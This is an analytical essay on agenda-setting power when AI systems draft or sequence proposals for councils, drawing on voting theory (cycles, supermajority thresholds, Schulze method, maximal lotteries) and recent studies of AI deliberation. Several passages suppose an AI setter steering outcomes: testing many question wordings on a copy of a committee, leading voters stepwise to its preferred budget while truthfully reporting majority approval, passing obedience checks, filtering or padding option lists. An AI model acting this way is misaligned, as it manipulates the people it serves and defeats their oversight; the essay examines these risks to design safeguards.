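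Low and colleagues found a conflict of this kind. They compared ten ways of producing a single statement from the opinions in a discussion, and had AI judges rate how well each statement represented the agents and how easily a policymaker could act on it. No method came first on both. A designer who cares most about representing the agents will therefore publish a different text from one who cares most about what a policymaker can act on.

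Anthis and colleagues measured such effects on a larger scale, in 5,947 discussions in which agents for simulated people discussed how to split a budget four ways. They scored each person's influence by the overlap between the budget that person wanted and the final one. A person who wanted 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% and got four equal shares would score 80 out of 100. People had more influence if their agents cooperated less, asked for specific numbers, or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than on any of the four other models tested. They also had more influence if their agents wrote longer messages or spoke later, neither of which has anything to do with the merits of a budget.

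Approval is a tempting goal because developers can measure it. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that satisfied users can be a sign of poor deliberation, since people may prefer agreement to a useful challenge. They have a similar worry about efficiency, because people need time to understand one another and change their minds. Their argument is about the quality of discussion, but it also applies to agendas. An AI that maximises approval has a reason to leave out a proposal that would start an argument, even if it would have won.

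### Clerks, crowds and AI advisers

Human staff have long held this kind of power. A city manager drafts the budget, a clerk arranges the agenda, and a committee's lawyers word its bills. Plott and Levine got the fleet they wanted for their flying club by designing the agenda themselves. An AI that drafts more carefully than an overworked clerk might make some councils fairer.

This objection is right about any one council, but an AI system differs from human clerks when many councils use the same one. Suppose 100 clerks each bias their town's budget by 1 million, upwards or downwards at random. The biases mostly cancel, so the net total is typically about 10 million. If all 100 towns use a model that biases each budget by 1 million in the same direction, the total is 100 million. Voters in any one town would see nothing unusual, since their budget would be only 1 million off.

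A second objection is that chaos shrinks in large electorates when opinion is well spread. This is a good reason not to expect an AI to lead voters in a national referendum from one extreme to another. But this effect doesn't protect a small council or cabinet, or a large electorate that can only accept or reject one proposal, as in Oregon's school budget votes.

One reply is that voters may soon have AI of their own. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes hypothetical assistants that learn a person's political views, advise on ballot questions and perhaps one day vote. They could read every amendment and work out where a sequence of votes would lead. This would prevent the worst outcomes when the agenda is fixed and votes follow the amendment procedure, but it may not be enough against a setter who adapts each proposal to the last vote.

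Assistants could do more by making rival proposals, which would break the setter's monopoly. They might also keep a pact to reject every proposal. Members 1 and 3 of the earlier four-policy council could not rely on each other to keep such a pact. In the Stanford simulation, the software enforced every deal an agent accepted, even if the agent later tried to back out. Software could enforce a pact among voters' assistants in the same way.

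Present systems fall well short of this. One student's agent voted against every one of her preferences without explaining why. In a study by Anthis and colleagues with 746 participants, people preferred being represented by an agent to giving their views to a single AI, but most would rather have taken part themselves. The assistants might also help the setter, since a record of what a voter wants and how strongly is what an agenda setter needs, and one company might run both systems. AI Frontiers raises the related worry that assistants might favour the views of the companies that built them.

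In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five AI agents discuss policy choices for 20 rounds. They fixed every source of randomness, so that repeating a discussion gave the same result. Changing the wording or layout of the question, but not its meaning, often led the committee to a different decision. This is closer to chaos in the physicist's sense than to McKelvey's theorem, because the agents' stated preferences shift. An AI agenda setter that drafts the question could exploit this by trying twenty versions on a copy of the committee and submitting the one that gets the answer it favours.

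### What "do what the vote decides" leaves open

A procedural alignment target tells an AI to serve the result of a fair process. Write the result of a vote as

$$x = f(P, R, a),$$

where $P$ stands for the members' preferences, $R$ for the voting rule and $a$ for the agenda. The instruction "do what the vote decides" refers to real people and a known rule, so it settles $P$ and $R$. It doesn't settle $a$.

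The order of votes doesn't always affect the outcome. If voters are sincere and use the amendment procedure, a Condorcet winner on the list wins in any order. But an AI that chose the order of votes on the council's surplus would have followed the instruction whichever of the three options won. If A, B and C vote sincerely, an AI that can also draft proposals could lead them to the budget at (6.7, 6.7) and truthfully report that a majority approved every step.

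Testing the AI for obedience wouldn't reveal this, because it would pass by carrying out the council's final vote, whichever of these outcomes won. Checking the count or interviewing the members about each vote wouldn't reveal it either, because the votes were real and the members meant them.

The gap is a particular problem for people who chose a procedural target to avoid writing their own values into the AI. When the instruction permits several outcomes, something else has to select one, such as a reward for speed, a value of $r$, a tie-breaking rule, or a habit the model picked up in training. The developers still influence the result, and less openly than if they had published a list of values, because few people think of a tie-breaking rule as a political position.

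If people set the agenda and the AI only carries out the decision, the instruction determines an outcome, but the AI then serves whoever set the agenda as well as the voters. If the AI drafts or sequences proposals itself, the target would have to specify who else may propose, how the order of votes is chosen and when voting stops.

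## Rules and duties that limit an agenda setter

Councils and parliaments already have rules about who may make proposals, how members vote on them and when the voting stops. Each rule takes a power away from the agenda setter, but she can often regain it in another way.

### A published agenda

If the setter must publish her proposals and their order before the first vote and keep to them, she can't choose each proposal in response to the previous vote. Under the amendment procedure, members who look ahead can then avoid every policy that the status quo covers. This is how the council of A, B and C avoids ending up at (6.7, 6.7), where the four-vote agenda leads sincere voters who start at (1, 1).

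Foresight restrains the setter only if the agenda is a plain list, though. Ali and colleagues point out that if she can bind herself to a plan for every contingency, she can reach any policy that a chain of majority votes leads to. Suppose she publishes the following plan for four rounds and has to keep to it.

| Budget in force | Her next proposal |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2.9, 2.9) |
| (2.9, 2.9) | (2.9, −2.8) |
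| (2.9, −2.8) | (−2.8, −2.8) |
| (−2.8, −2.8) | (6.7, 6.7) |

The proposals are the same as before, but a rejected proposal now comes back in the next round. If members reject (2.9, 2.9) in the first round, they have three rounds left and will finish at (−2.8, −2.8). If they accept it, they will finish at (6.7, 6.7), which B and C slightly prefer. B and C therefore pass it, and they pass the other three for the same reason. The flow chart of votes thus leads the council to the budget that a list would have prevented, even though the flow chart looks more informative.

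A plain list still makes the setter's threats binding. In a council this small, she can use them to get her own ideal point.

### Separate votes on separate issues

A single-subject rule confines each proposal to one topic. A right to divide the question lets a member demand separate votes on the parts of a proposal. Both limit the setter's power to bundle issues.

A setter who adapts her proposals then can't add a third issue to escape a dead end, or attach payments to an unrelated decision.

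The rule depends on who decides what counts as one subject. A city budget is arguably a single subject, but each line is a separate dimension. A stricter rule that requires a vote on every line can defeat packages that most members want. Suppose five members are considering a library, a pool and a bus lane. Member 1 wants the library and the pool, member 2 wants the library and the bus lane, and member 3 wants the pool and the bus lane. Members 4 and 5 want none. Each member prefers the result that matches her wishes on more projects.

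| Proposal | Members for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 1 and 2 | Fails 3–2 |
| Pool | 1 and 3 | Fails 3–2 |
| Bus lane | 2 and 3 | Fails 3–2 |
| All three together | 1, 2 and 3 | Passes 3–2 |

After the separate votes, three of the five members disagree with the result on two of the three projects. If any member can demand a division, member 4 alone can defeat the package.

*Equilibria in a Hypercube Spatial Voting Model* (2024) offers some support for separate votes. In its model, two candidates compete by offering packages of yes-or-no positions. If they reach an equilibrium, and no issue splits the voters exactly in half, both candidates offer the position that a majority prefers on each issue. But an equilibrium may not exist. The example has none, because a candidate who offered nothing would lose to one who offered all three projects.

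### Amendments and forced votes

Giving other members the right to offer amendments breaks the setter's monopoly on proposals. A procedure called an "open rule" doesn't necessarily give them that right. In the version that Ali and colleagues study, the setter can move the current policy to a final vote, but nobody else can propose anything, and she does as well as under the other procedures.

Who makes the last proposal also matters. In the council with four policies, police is the status quo, and the setter gets guards if she makes all three proposals. Suppose instead that she makes the first two, someone else makes the third, and everyone looks ahead.

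| Who makes the last proposal | Final policy |
|---|---|
| Setter | Guards |
| Member 1 | Police |
| Member 2 | Roads |
| Member 3 | Tax cut |

In every row, the last proposer gets their first choice. A council that always gives the last amendment to the same member has replaced one agenda setter with another, so it would do better to choose that member by lot.

Members cannot amend a proposal that a gatekeeper blocks from consideration, so they need a right to force a vote on it. In the US House of Representatives, a majority of members can sign a discharge petition to bring a bill to the floor without the committee's consent.

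The gatekeeping committee in the earlier example wanted 70 million and the floor's median member wanted 50 million, so the committee could protect any status quo between 50 and 90 million. If signing a petition had no downside for members, the committee could protect none of them, because every member at or below the median would gain from forcing a vote.

Signing may be costly, however, if party leaders punish it. Suppose each member finds signing as bad as moving the budget $c$ million further from her ideal point. When the status quo $q$ is above 50, members at or below the median gain exactly $q - 50$ from the vote, and nobody gains more. The petition therefore succeeds only if

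$$q - 50 > c .$$

If $c$ is 12, the committee can still protect every status quo from just above 50 to 62. Requiring fewer signatures wouldn't change this, because when the gain is too small for the median member, it is too small for everyone, but it would help if some members, such as the opposition, faced a smaller penalty for signing. Secret signatures would also help, since leaders couldn't tell whom to punish.

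If the right to force a vote is too easy to use, members may demand more votes than the chamber has time to hold. Whoever schedules the votes then decides which ones take place.

### A final vote against the status quo

Some chambers end with a vote between the amended proposal and the existing policy, so the setter can't pass anything that would lose to the existing policy in a direct vote. In the council with four policies, this rules out guards and roads, because only the tax cut beats police.

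The final vote has to compare the outcome with the policy in force at the start of the session. Ali and colleagues note that their theorem also covers a chamber that considers several bills before a deadline, each with its own final vote. The setter could replace police with the tax cut in one bill, the tax cut with roads in the next, and roads with guards in the third. Every bill would beat the policy it replaced. One more vote at the end of the session, between the latest policy and the original one, would prevent this.

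Requiring a final vote against the status quo also protects members less when the status quo is worse for them. If schools close when voters reject a budget, the vote helps the setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model, because voters may accept a budget they dislike to keep the schools open.

### How large a majority?

Under a supermajority rule, each step in a setter's sequence needs more votes to pass than under simple majority rule. If the threshold is high enough, there is at least one policy that no alternative can defeat.

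Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked out how high the threshold has to be. Suppose there are $n$ voters and $d$ issues, and a proposal needs $q$ votes to replace the current policy. Whatever the voters' preferences, as long as these are continuous and convex, a stable policy is certain to exist if and only if

$$q > \frac{d}{d+1}\,n .$$

Preferences that rank policies by distance meet these conditions. The theorem also assumes that the policy space includes its boundary and has no holes or dents.

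The threshold is just over half with one issue, just over two-thirds with two, and just over ten elevenths with ten. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, explain why no lower threshold is enough. If one voter is at each corner of a triangle, as with A, B and C, then wherever the policy is, two of the three can move it closer to both of them. Two-thirds of the votes can therefore always replace it. With ten issues, the same construction uses eleven voters, and ten of them can replace any policy.

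Greenberg also proved that to guarantee an unbeaten option among $T$ options, the number of votes required to defeat an option must exceed $\frac{T-1}{T}n$. Counting voters shows why this is enough. If every option lost to another, there would be a cycle of at most $T$ victories. Fewer than $n/T$ voters would be missing from the winning side of each victory, so fewer than $n$ would be missing from one or more of them. At least one voter would then have supported every victory in the cycle, which is impossible because she would have to prefer each option to the next all the way round.

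A stable policy doesn't rule out cycles among other policies. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) point out in *On 64%-Majority Rule* that without restrictions on preferences, cycles are possible under any threshold below unanimity. For example, if 100 voters rank 100 options in the same circular order, each starting from a different option, then every option beats the next 99–1.

Caplin and Nalebuff show that requiring a 64% majority is enough to eliminate all cycles if voters' attitudes are similar enough. They assume limits on both individual preferences and how those preferences vary across the population. Roughly, opinion has to spread out from one broad centre, without separate camps. No policy can then beat the average voter's ideal point.

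The simplest case is a large electorate spread evenly over a region without holes or dents. Anyone who challenges the average voter's ideal point wins the voters on one side of a line that doesn't pass through it. In a triangle, the most lopsided line leaves just under five-ninths of the voters on the challenger's side. With $d$ issues, the challenger's share can't exceed

$$1 - \left(\frac{d}{d+1}\right)^d .$$

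The table compares this with Greenberg's threshold.

| Issues | Threshold for any distribution of opinion | Threshold for an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |
| Very many | Approaches 100% | Approaches 63.2% |

The last figure is $1 - 1/e$, so 64% is the smallest whole percentage that is always enough. But a council can't rely on 64% without checking how opinion is distributed. If voters form three equal camps that share the ideal points of A, B and C, any two camps together have 66.7% of the vote and can still replace any policy.

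Crès and Ünver observe that constitutions and company charters rarely require majorities above 70%, even though elections can involve dozens of issues. They suggest that ideology makes lower thresholds workable by linking positions across issues. In their model, candidates can offer only platforms along a few randomly chosen ideological dimensions. Starting from Greenberg's worst case, they prove that as the number of issues grows, the average voter's position almost surely becomes stable under simple majority rule. This protection lasts only while proposals stay within those dimensions, and a setter who drafts unusual combinations of policies, with or without AI, could make proposals outside them.

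### What a supermajority costs

The drawback of a supermajority rule is that it protects the status quo even if no one would choose it today. Suppose nine members want budgets of 10 million, 20 million, and so on up to 90 million.

| Votes needed | Status quos that no proposal can replace | Largest budget a setter can pass if the fallback is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 50 | 100 |
| 6 of 9 | 40 to 60 | 80 |
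| 8 of 9 | 20 to 80 | 40 |

A higher threshold restrains a setter who wants a large budget, because she has to satisfy members who want less. But it helps a setter who likes the current policy. If the budget is 80 and changing it takes eight of nine votes, no cut can pass, even though seven members want one.

A setter who can attach payments to a decision and adapt her proposals can overcome any of these thresholds except unanimity, as she did when dividing the grant. Ali and colleagues prove that the same is true under any voting rule that gives no member a veto, even if some members have more votes than others.

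This fits Greenberg's formula. If a setter divides a grant among $n$ members and a project of her own, she chooses $n+1$ shares that add up to the total, so the decision has $n$ dimensions. The formula then requires more than $n^2/(n+1)$ votes, which is more than $n-1$, so only unanimity is enough. Each member who could receive money adds a dimension, and the required majority rises with the number of members.

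### Voting rules that ignore the order

Under voting rules that compare all the options at once, the setter has no order of votes to control. Suppose nine members rank the three uses of the surplus as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Police | Roads | Tax cut |
| 3 | Roads | Tax cut | Police |
| 2 | Tax cut | Police | Roads |

Police beats roads 6–3, roads beats the tax cut 7–2, and the tax cut beats police 5–4. Under the amendment procedure with sincere voting, any of the three could win.

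The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine can use, compares options by the chains of victories between them. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory. The chain from police to roads to the tax cut has a strength of 6, because the weaker of its two victories had six votes. The strongest chain from the tax cut to police has a strength of 5. Police also has a stronger chain to roads than roads has to police, so police wins. In effect, the method ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle.

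A maximal lottery picks the winner at random, with probabilities that no single option can beat on average. Let $p(x)$ be the chance of option $x$, and let $m(x,y)$ be the number of voters who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the number who prefer $y$ to $x$. The chances must satisfy

$$\sum_x p(x)\,m(x,y) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every option } y .$$

In the example, police has a 5/9 chance of being chosen, the tax cut 3/9 and roads 1/9. In the original three-member council, where every majority was 2–1, each option has a one-third chance. The Schulze method would leave those three options tied. Members may find a result drawn by lot hard to accept, though, since a majority always prefers some other option when there is a cycle.

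Both methods are immune to changes in order, but whoever chooses the list of options can still choose the winner.

| Options on the list | Schulze winner |
|---|---|
| Police, roads, tax cut | Police |
| Roads, tax cut | Roads |
| Police, tax cut | Tax cut |

When majority preferences form a three-way cycle, a better voting formula would not stop the person who writes the list from changing the result by leaving out an option. Whichever of the three a rule picks, a majority prefers one of the others. If the list includes only those two, any rule that follows the majority in a choice between two will pick the option the majority prefers instead of the original winner.

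The choice of rule matters more when there is a Condorcet winner. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2008) discusses the principle that adding or removing a candidate with no chance of winning should not affect the result. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, violates this principle, and the paper gives an example with 100 voters and four candidates.

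| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 47 | x, y, z, w |
| 49 | y, z, x, w |
| 4 | w, x, y, z |

Suppose the Borda count gives one point for last place and one more for each place above it. With all four candidates, y beats x by 345 points to 298. Without z, x wins 247–245. Every voter ranks z below y, so z cannot win, but a setter who wants y can add z as a decoy. The Schulze method elects x either way, because x beats every other candidate in a pairwise vote. Such rules therefore leave the setter with less power, but still some.

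### When a stable committee attracts lobbyists

If a group always had a Condorcet winner on its list, an agenda setter could not manipulate members who look ahead by choosing the order of votes. In *No Way Out*, Anesi and Yu (2025) argue that this stability exposes a committee to another kind of manipulation. They study committees that decide repeatedly and learn about a policy only by trying it.

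Suppose a council funds one after-school programme each year, and a lobby group favours programme 1. Without the group's influence, the council would choose programme 2 in the first year and programme 1 in the next two. If the group got programme 1 chosen in the first year as well, the plan could backfire, because the council would learn about the programmes in a different order and might then choose a third one.

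The group's interference can't backfire, and may gain it a year, if there is a Condorcet winner whatever the council learns. Programme 2 was the Condorcet winner at the start, and the council learns nothing about the others from a trial of programme 1. So programme 2 still beats every other untried programme, and the council chooses 1 or 2 in the second year. If it chooses 1, the group already has two years of its programme. If it chooses 2, it has tried both and knows what it would have known without the interference, so it chooses 1 in the third year.

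Anesi and Yu prove a general version in which members can be uncertain about what each trial will reveal. It covers many ways of learning, including irrational ones, and with suitable rules for ties it extends to thresholds other than a simple majority. In their example of a committee that doesn't meet the stability condition, a group that forces an early trial of its policy gets that policy for only one period. If the group had waited, it would have got the policy in every period after the first.

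Their conclusion that every such institution is open to manipulation depends on an unusual definition of capture. A committee is "prone to capture" if a successful push for a policy never reduces how often the committee later chooses it, and at some point increases it. The definition doesn't measure how easy it is to influence the committee or what it costs. The theorem also doesn't imply that a committee with majority cycles is safe from lobbyists, since a push may help them there too. But it does give a reason to be cautious about stability. If a council nearly always follows a predictable majority, a supplier can offer a free first year without worrying that the trial will send the council to a competitor.

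### Four duties for an AI

A chamber's rules apply to an AI agenda setter as much as to a human one. Developers or councils could give the AI additional duties. The four duties below follow from the theory, not from experience with AI systems.

An AI could be required to disclose when a result depends on the order of votes. After the vote on the surplus, it would tell the council that the tax cut won but that police or roads would have won under other orders. Members could then decide whether to accept the result.

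This is difficult because the AI has to know how members would have voted on pairs that never came up. Suppose it predicts each member's choice between two options correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. In a three-member council, it gets the winner of a 2–1 vote right about 83% of the time, and all three winners in the cycle only about 57% of the time. A false warning could discredit a sound decision. In a policy space, nearly every result depends on the agenda, so a simple warning would appear almost every time and members would learn to ignore it. The AI would instead need to estimate how far another agenda could have moved the result. Disclosing the cycle before the vote would also show members how to exploit it themselves.

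A duty to show rejected options addresses filtering and helps people use a right to force a vote. But if a system drafts 32 statements and puts one forward, few people will read the other 31. If the AI summarises them, its summary becomes another filter.

Showing a random sample would be more practical. If participants see three of the 31 rejected statements, any particular one has about a 10% chance of appearing. If the filter drops a clearly better statement in each of 50 groups, the chance that none of those statements appears in its group's sample is under 1%, so an auditor who compared the groups would probably notice. But the sample can't reveal an option that the AI never drafted, and an AI could fill the list with weak options to make its favourite look good.

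The AI could also have a duty to propose only uncovered policies. This would rule out guards and (6.7, 6.7) but leave police, roads and the tax cut, which are the options members disagree about.

The policies this duty excludes also depend on the list of options. Without the tax cut, police beats everything and is the only uncovered policy. An AI that drafts the list could therefore keep to this duty and still decide the result. Guards is excluded either way, because everyone prefers police to it whatever else is on the list.

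Finally, the AI could return the choice of agenda to the council. Bachmann and colleagues similarly want people to decide democratically how much weight each group of stakeholders should have in decisions about AI development, so that technical arguments can't override what the public wants. They suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could do this.

But a vote on the agenda can have the same cycle as the vote it governs. Each of the three options for the surplus wins under a different voting order, so members who know this will rank the orders as they rank the options, and their majorities will form the same cycle. Someone then has to choose the order in which the council votes on those orders.

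A council can avoid this by adopting a standing rule before it knows what it will vote on. The rule still has to be hard to exploit. If options enter in the order people submit them, everyone has a reason to submit last, because the last option wins the vote on the surplus. If the council draws the order by lot after submissions close, police, roads and the tax cut each have a one in three chance of winning. An AI that drafts the options could still change those chances by deciding what goes into the draw.
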